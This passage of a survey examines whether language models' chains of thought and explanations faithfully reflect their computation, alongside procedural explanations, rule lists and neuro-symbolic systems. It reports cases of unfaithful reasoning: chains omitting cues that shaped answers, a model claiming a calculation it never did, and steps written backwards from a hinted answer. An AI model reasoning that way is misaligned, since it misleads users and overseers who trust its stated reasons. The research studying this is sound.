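A planted cue can show that a chain of thought left out something that mattered, because the experimenter knows what changed the answer. It doesn't show whether the rest of the chain is faithful. Mentioning the cue doesn't prove that a chain is faithful either, because the model could mention a cue, such as a professor's opinion, without having used it.

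*Position* (2026) describes a test that relies more on the content of the chain. The experimenter changes the part of the question that is decisive according to the chain, then checks whether the new answer is the one the chain implies. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan "because the applicant missed a payment". If it still recommends refusal when the record shows no missed payments, the stated reason was not decisive. This test treats the explanation as a claim about other inputs, as one would when testing a procedure.

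### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue from such evidence in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought are often unfaithful, giving an incorrect picture of how models reach their answers, and are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability".

Zaman and Srivastava reply that the cue test doesn't distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. A network performs a very large number of operations simultaneously, so any account of its computation in a few sentences has to leave things out. A chain that never mentions the professor may still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately. They offer three kinds of evidence.

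They first applied other tests to the chains that had failed the cue test. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. Another test involved training a model to forget the content of a single step, then checking whether this changed the answer it gave without a chain. In at least half of the cases that could be tested for that small model, forgetting at least one of the steps on its own changed the answer. These results show that the chains, or the knowledge they express, affected the answer, but not that the chains describe the computation correctly.

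Next, they had each model write 128 chains for the same question. If n of these switch to the suggested answer and c of those mention the cue, the probability that a random selection of k contains at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 4, for instance, this is 1 − 70/210, or two thirds. For one model and the professor cue, the probability was close to 0.9 with 16 chains. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and for the hidden label and the black squares, more chains made little difference.

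Zaman and Srivastava infer from the rise that the cue shapes the reasoning every time but is only sometimes written down. They argue that random faithfulness would not produce this pattern. But if each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be about 89%. For a cue that hardly any chain mentions, the same calculation would give a nearly flat line. The experiment shows that these models can mention the professor, but this does not help a user who reads only one chain.

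The third kind of evidence is the strongest. It separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer a probability of 0.10 with the original question and its original chain. (These numbers are invented.)

- If the experimenter adds the cue to the question but keeps the original chain, the probability rises to 0.35. The *direct effect* is 0.25.
- If the experimenter keeps the original question but inserts the chain that the model wrote when it had the cue, the probability rises to 0.40. The *indirect effect*, through the chain, is 0.30.

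Zaman and Srivastava set out to measure chains that do not mention the cue. Even so, the professor cue's indirect effect, through the chain, was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Such chains therefore do more than justify an answer that was already fixed. The hidden label affected the answer mostly directly, and the black squares mostly through the chain.

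All of these experiments depend on a language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to judge whether a chain mentions the cue, and its judgments were unreliable. In their own check, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the first set of tests on chains that contained none of the cue's words, and the findings did not change.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they report that Barez and colleagues see chains as useful for communication and call for additional checks. Incompleteness is also a failure in its own right for a procedural explanation, because the argument from the executor requires that only the steps influence the prediction. A direct effect means that something else influenced it too. When the cue works through the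 chain, the steps may well lead to the answer, but the cue helped determine which steps the model wrote, so the chain does not show why the model argued for A.

### Results without the operations

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains how a language model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer even if the text doesn't show how the model reached it. The paper compares the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words let the person continue the work from one interval to the next, but they don't have to record the thinking within an interval, and the person may use private abbreviations that an observer would misread.

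Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the products:

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1.

A program that calculates 42 needs the five numbers before it, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" alone doesn't show how the program uses them. The program could also store each number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the 10 before each calculation. It would work equally well, but anyone who assumed the stored numbers were the ones used in the calculation would be misled.

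On this view, a chain of thought is a series of results, and the operations that produce them take place inside the network. Levy and colleagues are right that the text's usefulness to a model is not evidence that it means the same thing to the model as to a reader. But they overstate the case when they call it established that the text is not a faithful explanation, because the evidence varies with the model and the task. Nor does the fact that models could use a private code show that they use one when they solve ordinary problems.

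A chain of thought can describe operations as well as results, as in the line "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1". Researchers have checked in one case whether the network does what such a line describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the network. One produces a rough estimate of the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate put the sum between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 would leave only 95.

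The researchers found that the model computes 95 differently from the way it describes when asked. It describes the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This description meets all four conditions for a procedural explanation, and the method gives the right answer for any two numbers.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. If so, its explanation of addition comes from human writing, like the justifications in NLP datasets, and doesn't describe what the network computes.

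This explanation came after the answer, so the finding does not directly concern chains of thought. A model that writes out a long addition digit by digit can use the carried 1 in its next step. If it does, the written steps may faithfully describe how it gets from one line to the next, though they would not show how it adds 6 and 9 to get 15.

In two cases from the same research, the model did write out its reasoning. When it had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, the researchers found internal activity that matched its written step of taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

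The researchers could distinguish these cases only by examining the network, and their method captures just part of what the network computes. Some of what it captures may come from the tools rather than the network. In 2025, it took a person several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, and a chain of thought can be thousands of words long.

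## Which tasks can be written out step by step

The school method of adding the units and carrying the 1 gives the right answer for any two numbers, whether or not a language model uses it. Few of the tasks that people give to language systems come with a method like that. Tan writes that procedures are possible only for some tasks but does not set out what rules out the others. There are at least four obstacles:

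- People can do the task but cannot say how they do it.
- People can name the steps, but the steps rest on terms that nobody has defined.
- The rules work, but they apply to few inputs or need an endless list of exceptions.
- The label comes from an outside process that people do not understand.

The table applies these to five tasks.

| Task | Steps that people can write out | What stops them from writing out the rest |
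|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | The calculation, once there is an equation | They get from the words to the equation without being able to say how |
| Finding married couples in sentences | Checks for phrases such as "and his wife" | Each rule applies to few sentences |
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | Matching words and applying rules of logic | The rules have too many exceptions |
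| Recognising sarcasm | Little more than a list of typical phrases | They cannot say how they recognise it, and the steps they name use undefined terms |
| Predicting how popular a post will be | Counting the shares afterwards | Nobody knows exactly what makes a post popular |

### What people know but cannot say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone who gets the message "Great, another meeting" from a colleague usually knows whether it is sarcastic. If asked why, they may mention the word "another" or the colleague's dislike of meetings. But the same message could be sincere if it came from someone else, or from the same colleague about a different project.

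Tan reports a ranking by the psychologists Wilson and Keil that helps to explain this, in which prediction requires the least depth, followed by understanding, explanation and theories. Labelling a dataset requires only prediction. In Tan's example, people know that they should not slap a stranger, but explaining why in detail might require a theory of morality.

The reasons people do give may be wrong. Tan cites research by Norton and others on admission decisions, in which people can use legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. A procedure built from those reasons would leave out the factor that mattered most. The problem is smaller when annotators can follow agreed guidelines, as they can for logical entailment, because they don't have to report on their own thinking.

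However, people's inability to describe their thinking only rules out getting a procedure by asking them for it. A procedure has to reach the right output, but its steps don't have to match anyone's thinking. BabbleLabble's annotators probably did not use the rules they wrote down to decide who was married, but many of the rules worked. For sarcasm, though, it is hard to see what the alternative steps would check.

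Word problems fall between the tasks that are easy to write out step by step and those that are hard. Suppose Ann has 12 apples, 5 more than Bob, and the question is how many Bob has. Most adults subtract without thinking. A programmer trying to write down how people know to subtract might begin with "if the problem contains 'more', add the numbers", which gives 17 instead of 7. Everything after the choice of operation is easy to write out.

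### Terms that nobody has defined

Tan compares the instructions that several projects gave annotators for writing explanations. For film reviews, Zaidan and others asked for the most important words and phrases "that would tell someone to see the movie". Sen and others asked for all the words that "reflect this sentiment". These instructions can lead to different answers. In "The acting is wonderful, but I wouldn't sit through it again", "wonderful" reflects a positive sentiment, but the sentence as a whole would hardly persuade anyone to see the film.

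Suppose someone turned the second instruction into a procedure that finds all the words reflecting a positive sentiment and all those reflecting a negative one, then outputs the label with more words. This looks like the film-review classifier's procedure, except that an undefined term replaces the two word lists. In "There isn't a slow moment in it", one reader may count "slow" as negative, while another counts the whole phrase as positive. Tan also notes that a review can contain both sentiments, and that its label then depends on which outweighs the other. Researchers usually ask only for the words that support the label, so the annotations do not record how the annotator weighed the two sides.

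Replacing the term with a word list would make its meaning precise, but the procedure would then perform a slightly different task. It would label reviews by the words on the list, so it would ignore "I walked out halfway," which contains none of them.

Sometimes only part of a procedure has this problem. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, discuss a set of murder mysteries in which the murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and the opportunity. This rule is exact, but the story may say only that the victim was about to change her will, and the reader has to decide whether this gives her nephew a motive.

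For sarcasm, the undefined term is the whole procedure, because the step "check whether the writer means the opposite of what the words say" only restates the task.

### Rules with gaps and exceptions

Anyone can check whether the exact phrase "and his wife" occurs between two names, but most sentences about married people don't contain it. A procedure that relies only on this phrase therefore has low *coverage*, which is the share of a task's inputs for which a procedure gives any answer.

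A programmer can always raise coverage to 100% by adding a default, such as "otherwise, output 'not married'". Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 sentences are about married couples, and that the rule applies to 40 sentences and is right about 36 of them. Without the default, the rule covers 4% of the sentences and is right on 90% of those. With the default, it gets 268 sentences wrong: the 4 from before and the 264 married couples it missed. Its accuracy is then 73.2%, only slightly better than the 70% from always answering "not married".

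More rules would help, but each new one tends to add less because the first rules cover the common phrases. Subramanian and colleagues' network for answering questions about passages of text had a similar gap, and it became less accurate without the module that answers directly.

In the entailment task, the rules apply often enough but have many exceptions. One useful rule is that a sentence stays true when an adjective is left out. For example, if a red car stopped, then a car stopped. But the rule fails for adjectives like "fake", "former" and "alleged", since a fake gun is not a gun and an alleged thief may not be a thief. A list of such adjectives would cover these cases, but not "No red car stopped", which doesn't imply that no car stopped. Abzianidze's program LangPro shows that a long enough list of rules can still handle many pairs, though it did not find a proof for every pair that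 needed one.

### Labels that come from outside

In all the tasks so far except predicting popularity, the right answer is whatever careful people would say. Tan, following Lai and others, calls these *emulation* tasks, because the system has to emulate human intelligence. Predicting popularity is a *discovery* task, in which the label comes from a social or biological process, such as the spread of a message or the effect of a medical treatment. Tan's other example is predicting which film quotes people will remember. In discovery tasks, a system may find patterns that people have not recognised.

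Most datasets of human explanations cover emulation tasks, and Tan gives good reason to be careful with the rest. People can write explanations for wrong labels and for tasks they are not good at. In one dataset, players explain their moves in a game, although the moves may often be poor. If annotators explained why certain posts became popular, they would probably give fluent reasons, but this wouldn't show that they could have predicted which posts would become popular.

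A discovery task also leaves more freedom in choosing the steps. A procedure for predicting shares only has to match the count, so it can use rules that no annotator would suggest, whereas a procedure for recognising sarcasm has to match people's judgements, including the ones they cannot explain.

### Science questions that did not fit into sentences

There is little evidence on how many tasks people can write out. One study that seems relevant is *What's in an Explanation?* (2016), in which Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to explain the answers to 432 multiple-choice science questions from American exams for third to fifth graders (roughly ages 8 to 11). They built the explanations from short sentences, taken where possible from study guides and dictionaries. For example, one question is which of four organisms has cells with cell walls. The answer is a pine tree, and the two-sentence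 explanation is that pine trees are plants and plant cells have walls.

They removed about 18% of the questions (the final count of 363 explanations implies 16%) because these required spatial, mathematical or other abstract knowledge that was hard to put into simple words. Later work kept the same restriction. *WorldTree* (2018) explains the answers to 1,680 questions and includes tables of facts for "non-spatial, non-mathematical" ones.

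Some questions in the 18% do have a procedure, and the mathematical ones are probably among the easiest to write out as steps. If a plant is 5 cm tall and grows 3 cm a week, its height after four weeks is 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 cm. Jansen and colleagues wanted sentences that each state one fact and that other explanations could reuse, and calculations do not fit that format well.

The other questions do not all have procedures either. The two sentences about the pine tree are facts, without instructions for using them. Someone could add the instruction "look up what kind of thing each organism is, and choose the one whose kind has cell walls", which would work with a table of facts, but only for questions of that form. The 18% therefore shows which knowledge is hard to state in simple sentences, but is little evidence of which tasks have steps.

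### Where chains of thought help

Language models can write a chain of thought for any task, so researchers can compare how much it helps on different tasks. If it raises accuracy on only some of them, one possible reason is that the rest have no useful steps to write out.

Sprague and colleagues made this comparison with 14 language models on 20 datasets. They tested each model both when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows average accuracy across all the models.

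| Type of task | Answer at once | Chain of thought | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Formal logic and other symbolic problems | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Factual knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning, such as the murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Some of the gains in mathematics were very large. With a chain of thought, the accuracy of the smallest Llama 3.1 model in the study rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The average for mathematics also includes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which the models did no better than guessing, with or without a chain of thought. Without GPQA, the average gain would be about 37 points.

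Sprague and colleagues also collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers by other researchers. The average gain from using a chain of thought was 14.2 points for symbolic problems, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logical reasoning. For all other tasks combined, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

The small gain for factual knowledge also came mostly from mathematics. Most of it was on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and on a harder version of it. Sprague and colleagues found that cases with an equals sign in the question or the model's response accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. This is a crude test, because a model that calculates will write an equals sign whatever the question is about. Still, the chains seem to have helped when there was something to calculate.

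A further experiment tested which part of the work benefits from a chain of thought. The models first wrote a plan, which was a Python program for maths problems and a set of formulas for logic problems. They then worked out the answer from the plan, either at once or step by step. In a third version, an ordinary interpreter or solver executed the plan instead. Having a plan did not produce most of the gain. Working through it step by step helped much more, and the interpreter or solver usually did better still. A chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results.

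For this reason, the gains are only indirect evidence of which tasks people can write out. A task's complete procedure may be so short that the model doesn't need to write it down. The marriage rule, for example, needs a single check. The questions in StrategyQA break down into several steps, but chains of thought raised the models' accuracy on them by only about 4 points on average. Sprague and colleagues suggest that this is because the steps are not hard to carry out.

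A large gain doesn't prove that there is a procedure, either. Writing things down evidently helped OpenAI's GPT-4o on the murder mysteries, where its score rose from 70.8% to 87.6%, but no basic operation decides whether someone had a motive.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, before models trained specifically to write long chains of thought became common, so the size of the gains may be out of date. The difference between types of task remains, though. When Datta and colleagues interrupted two newer reasoning models in 2026, the provisional answers changed far more often on maths problems than on multiple-choice questions. Their experiment measured how often answers changed, not whether accuracy improved, and both models were fairly small.

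### Rules that a computer finds in data

A procedure does not have to come from someone who already knows how to do the task. A computer can search for one in data, and the best-known example concerns a discovery task. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that looks for short lists of rules. They applied it to the records of 6,907 people who had been arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. This is a typical result:

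1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict "yes".
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict "yes".
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict "yes".
4. Otherwise, predict "no".

A reader starts at the top of the list and stops at the first rule that fits. For a 30-year-old with two prior offences, none of the first three rules fits, so the prediction is "no". Every step has a fixed meaning and uses terms that people understand. The default at the end ensures that the list gives a prediction for every case.

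CORELS chooses the list with the lowest value of

(share of people for whom the prediction is wrong) + λ × (number of rules, not counting the default).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. Angelino and colleagues used 0.005, so an extra rule had to remove errors for at least half a percent of the 6,217 people in the training data, or about 31 people. CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". There are about 1.8 million ways to choose three of them and put them in order, and far more for longer lists. CORELS avoids testing every list by building lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates a score that no continuation could beat. If that score is no better than the score of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. When there are no lists left to try, the best one found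 is certain to be the best possible list for the training data and those conditions.

Angelino and colleagues repeated this ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the people to test the result. Seven of the lists were equivalent to the one above, and three had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of the people held back. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts and based on more than 130 questions, was right for 66.0% of the same people. The difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests.

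Neither result is impressive, since 46% of the people faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. But this does not seem to be because the rules are short. Angelino and colleagues tried eight other methods, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues from results like this that people are wrong to assume a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin, who also helped to develop CORELS, observes that the list looks like a rule of thumb someone made up without data. Another of Rudin's examples is a table, with points also chosen by a program, for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a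 point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and certain prior arrests add more. A score of s corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^(1 − s)). A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, a risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old with none scores −1, a risk of 11.9%.

These programs found their rules without anyone needing to understand why people reoffend. The same method could produce a rule list that predicts how popular a post will be, perhaps from the time of day and the author's number of followers. The list would be a procedure even if nobody could say why it worked, though only a test could show how well it predicted.

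The program still relied on people to define the age groups. Angelino and colleagues used five, with narrower ones for young people, instead of the three in the original data. The program could use "aged 18 to 20" only because they had included it as a possible condition.

### Predictions without reasons

One reply to this counterexample is that such rules predict the outcome without giving a reason for it. For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the list predicts "yes", and the complete explanation is that he is male and 19. He can check that the rule applies to him, but he may fairly object that many people his age share these characteristics and that neither is something he has done.

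The point is clearer in another rule list from Angelino and colleagues, which predicts whether the New York police will find a weapon on someone they stop and search. It predicts "yes" if the stop took place on transit authority property or if the officer noticed a suspicious bulge or object. Unlike a bulge in a coat, being in a subway station is not a reason to suspect a weapon, and it may be a useful predictor only because of whom the police choose to search there.

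Angelino and colleagues accept this limit, describing their models as "predictive only" and warning against basing policy on them, because the models do not identify causes. Rudin likewise uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. By that standard, the rule about transit property explains a prediction just as well as the rule about the bulge. The objection is valid against anyone who treats the rules as an account of crime, but not against the rules as procedural explanations.

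### The kind of data

A more serious objection is that these examples all use convenient data. Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, in practice tables with columns such as age and number of arrests. For such data, the evidence goes beyond recidivism. In a 2018 competition to predict who would fail to repay a loan, the organisers asked for a black box and a separate explanation of it, but interpretable models were just as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other on the same data.

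Rudin offers a tentative explanation for this. When data are limited and noisy, many different models can come close to the best accuracy. Rudin calls all the models within a certain distance of the best one the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The recidivism results fit this explanation, since very different methods did equally well.

The same argument is less encouraging for tasks where one kind of model performs far better than the others. Rudin acknowledges that neural networks have brought major gains in image recognition, and that short rules make no sense there because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Individual words do have meaning, but sarcasm and entailment depend on how words combine. A program could learn a rule such as "if the message contains 'great' and 'another', output 'sarcastic'", but it would have the same gaps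 and exceptions as a rule written by a person.

For images, Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. To recognise a clay-colored sparrow, it compares the bird's head with a typical head of that species, and does the same for the throat and feathers. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and outputs the species with the highest total. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The comparisons determine the label, and anyone can repeat the addition. But the network learned what makes two heads similar, and a reader can check that step only by looking at the two pictures and judging.

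## Procedures that contain judgement steps

Like the bird network, some language systems combine steps that anyone can repeat with steps that require judgement. Their designers write out the structure of the task. In a *judgement step*, a language model or a person makes an assessment that nobody has written out, and the step's outcome depends on it. Basic operations carry out the other steps.

### Did Aristotle use a laptop?

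The questions in StrategyQA show how far a task can be broken down. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which consists of yes-or-no questions whose wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) contrasts the title question with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which does reveal them. StrategyQA's annotators broke each question into about three steps on average and attached paragraphs containing the facts. The table shows one way to break down the title question.

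| Step | Result | Is it a basic operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the year Aristotle died | 322 BC | Yes, given a table of dates |
| Look up the year of the first laptop | Early 1980s | Only once someone has decided what counts as a laptop |
| Check whether the second year is later than the first | It is later | Yes |
| If it is later, output "no" | "No" | Yes |

The judgement in the second step does not affect the answer here. People may disagree about which portable computer was the first laptop, but every candidate appeared more than 2,000 years after Aristotle died.

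A more important judgement, made before the first step, is recognising that the question depends on dates. The steps show only the result of that insight, much as an equation shows only the result of working out how to set up a word problem. The same steps also fail on some very similar questions. For example, Margaret Thatcher died in 2013, so the dates show that she could have used a laptop, but not whether she did.

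### Programs with gaps in them

An ordinary interpreter cannot run a program that contains a judgement step. In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a language model simulates the lines that the interpreter cannot run. For example, a program can count the sarcastic messages in a list by going through them one at a time and adding 1 whenever "is_sarcastic(message)" is true. Python has no such function, so the language model supplies "true" or "false" for each message, and the interpreter does the counting. A reader can see which messages the system counted, but not why the model considered them sarcastic.

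*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) uses a method called *program trace prompting*. The prompt gives a language model a list of named steps, with a description of each step's inputs and output, and three worked examples. Each example is a trace, which is the record a program would print as it ran. For a new question, the model writes a trace in the same format. It never receives working code, and no interpreter runs the steps.

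One task is to decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For a sentence in which the footballer Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown, a correct trace goes like this:

1. The step "sport_for" takes "Santi Cazorla" and returns "soccer".
2. The same step takes "scored a touchdown" and returns "NFL football and rugby".
3. The step "consistent_sports" takes these two results and returns "false", so the answer is "no".

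Nobody could write "sport_for" as an ordinary program that works for every athlete and every phrase. With a model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series, the method answered 86.4% of questions from 23 varied tasks correctly, versus 85.5% with ordinary chains of thought. Several smaller models did noticeably worse with it.

### Testing whether a step uses only its declared inputs

The same language model writes the whole trace and can use any earlier text at any point, even though the trace looks like the output of a program. A step may therefore use more than its declared inputs, just as the modules in Subramanian and colleagues' networks performed each other's tasks.

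Cohen and Cohen can test this because the format lets them give the model a single step on its own. They first tried 16 steps whose results an ordinary program could check. The model got 91.0% right when given the steps in isolation and 97.5% within a full trace. The surrounding text evidently helps, though some of the failures occurred because the model continued past the step it was given.

They call a step *modular* if its output depends only on which step it is and on its declared inputs. Let Fᵢ be the name of step i, Xᵢ its inputs and Yᵢ its output. The step is modular if

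P(Yᵢ | Fᵢ, Xᵢ) = P(Yᵢ | F₁, …, Fᵢ, X₁, …, Xᵢ, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

In other words, the rest of the trace up to that point makes no difference to the probabilities of the possible outputs. The test has four stages:

1. Stop a trace at the step in question and have the model carry out that step alone, with only its declared inputs.
2. Put the new output into the trace in place of the old one.
3. Have the model complete the trace from there.
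4. Over many questions, compare the new traces with the originals by the number of correct answers, the number of steps and the order in which the steps occur.

If the step is modular, the two sets of traces should not differ systematically. Where Cohen and Cohen found a difference, they also restarted traces without replacing anything, because restarting a trace could itself change what follows.

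To show why correct answers alone are a poor measure, they sabotaged "consistent_sports" by removing its first input, which left it with one sport and nothing to compare it with. Accuracy did not fall (98.4%, against 97.4% before), because the model found the missing sport earlier in the trace. When they made the model carry out the step alone, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time. Accuracy was still 97.4%, because the model often added a second, correct "consistent_sports" step when it completed the trace, so the only sign of the problem was that the traces were slightly longer.

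Cohen and Cohen then tested about 25 steps from 12 language tasks, and only three showed a significant change. Two were from a task about errors in translations from German, and the third was from a task about logical fallacies. Restarting the trace may explain the third. Steps in the more algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating "not" in a logical expression, were more problematic.

One of the unaffected steps was "is_sarcastic", which suggests that the model judged sarcasm from the inputs it was supposed to use. But the test can only detect violations of modularity, and with around 30 examples per task it could easily miss a weak dependence. It also doesn't show how the model gets from the inputs to the output.

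### Supplying missing premises

More recent systems return to logic solvers and use the language model for a narrower task. A solver can use only the premises it receives, and people leave many premises out. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a children's reading exercise. The pupil reads that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and has to decide whether this is because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A solver returns "unknown", because the text does not mention that white surfaces reflect light.

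Their system, ARGOS, looks for such premises in rounds:

1. The solver works out which simple statements follow from the premises so far, such as "the fox turns white in winter".
2. A language model receives one or two of these statements and completes a rule that begins with them, such as "if the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun".
3. The model scores the rule from 0 to 1 for whether it is common sense and again for whether it is relevant. If both scores are above 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule to the premises.
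4. The solver tries the question again.

An answer from ARGOS can come from the solver or from a vote. If the solver cannot decide, the language model also answers the question five times with a chain of thought. ARGOS accepts the majority answer if the agreement is strong enough, and it requires less agreement after each round.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on true-or-false questions with some common-sense information missing. FOLIO contains the expert-written logic problems on which Pan and colleagues tested LOGIC-LM, and CLUTRR contains puzzles about family relationships.

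| Method | FOLIO | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 20 chains of thought | 71% | 69% |
| ARGOS with the solver only | 59% | 72% |
| ARGOS with the solver and the vote | 81% | 76% |

The added premises help. But on FOLIO the full system is 22 points more accurate than the solver-only version, so many of its correct answers probably come from the vote. For those answers, the user has only chains of thought, which are uncertain explanations.

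Cotnareanu and colleagues also report that 85% of ARGOS's correct answers on FOLIO had faithful reasoning, compared with 72% for chains of thought, and that the figure was 100% when the solver decided the answer. They judged faithfulness by checking by hand whether the reasoning was correct. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, however, an answer from the solver would be faithful to the system even if an added premise were false.

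Some of the added rules may be false, since the common-sense score classified only 76% of a sample of 50 proposed rules correctly. The harm may be limited, because on CLUTRR, where the complete set of family rules is known, the added rules never changed the logically correct answer. Readers can also see the rules, remove any they reject, and run the solver again.

Premises can also contradict one another, often because of translation errors. In ordinary logic, one contradiction makes the whole set useless. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents SSR, a system that handles contradictions by giving each premise a weight w = e^(−H), where H measures the language model's average uncertainty per token as it wrote the premise. SSR then keeps the consistent set of premises with the highest total weight.

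Suppose the model writes "anyone with a licence may drive" (H = 0.1), "Ann has a licence" (H = 0.2) and "Ann may not drive" (H = 0.5). The weights are about 0.90, 0.82 and 0.61. Any two of these premises are consistent, but the three together are not, so SSR drops the third, which has the lowest weight. The weights reflect how sure the model was of its text, not how likely each premise is to be true. Using equal weights instead made little difference for one small model, lowering its accuracy on FOLIO from 64.5% to 64.0%.

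If the premises allow more than one answer, the solver searches for one extra fact that would settle the question. The language model then decides whether that fact follows from the problem or from common sense. This judgement is much smaller than answering the whole question, and a reader can see what it was. If the translation contains too many unusable formulas, SSR uses a chain of thought instead.

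With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, SSR got 78.1% of a sample of FOLIO problems right, compared with 74.5% for chains of thought and 76.4% for LOGIC-LM's method. SSR can also turn the solver's work into a readable chain of steps. Wang and colleagues counted a chain as correct only if the answer was right and every step was properly justified. For FOLIO, 42.2% of the chains met this standard, so for many problems the system could reach the right answer without a sound explanation.

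With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 106 of the 199 FOLIO problems went to the fallback. The fallback was right on 59% of them, while the solver was right on 80% of the rest. This gap is partly due to selection, since problems that are hard to translate also tend to be hard to solve.

### Manuals that someone has to interpret

Medicine and law often have manuals that already set out the structure of a task. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on two such tasks. The first is medical coding, which means turning a hospital's discharge summary into the official codes for the patient's diagnoses. Its manual consists of 120 pages of guidelines, a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list defining 34,502 codes. The second is calculating the offence level of someone convicted in an American federal court.

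One of the legal cases involves a conspiracy to commit bank fraud and another to sell marijuana. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The fraud starts at 7 points. The manual adds 16 for the size of the loss, 2 for the number of victims, 2 for sophisticated means and 3 for the defendant's role, which makes 30.
2. The marijuana offence starts at 24 points, plus 2 for maintaining premises for drugs and 3 for the defendant's role, which makes 29.
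3. Because the two levels are so close, the rules for combining offences add 2 to the higher one, which makes 32.
4. Accepting responsibility takes off 3, so the offence level is 29.

The additions are basic operations, but the manual's rules cannot determine in advance whether a particular fraudster's means were sophisticated, and two careful lawyers could disagree about the same facts. Medical coders make similar judgements, such as whether a chronic illness mentioned in the record was active enough during the stay to report.

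Soni and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the manuals in four ways, from a single search to a sequence of specialised workers. At best, the model produced exactly the right set of codes for 1% of 1,000 patients and the right offence level for 15.5% of 200 legal cases. Many answers were partly right. The most accurate set-up for sentencing was off by 2.34 offence levels on average, and the best set-up for coding found 37% of the correct codes.

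These results are poor evidence about judgement. Of 50 failures that Soni and colleagues examined, 38 were mainly failures of consistency. Typically, the model started from the wrong diagnosis or guideline and then followed the manual sensibly from there. The analysis does not identify whether that first error came from bad judgement, a failed search or an oversight. Soni and colleagues also chose the offence level over the final sentence because judges have discretion over sentences, and they acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out tasks that depend more heavily on human judgement. The benchmark does show that a complete manual is not enough for a model to follow it reliably, even where most of the rules are explicit.

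### The arithmetic of chained judgements

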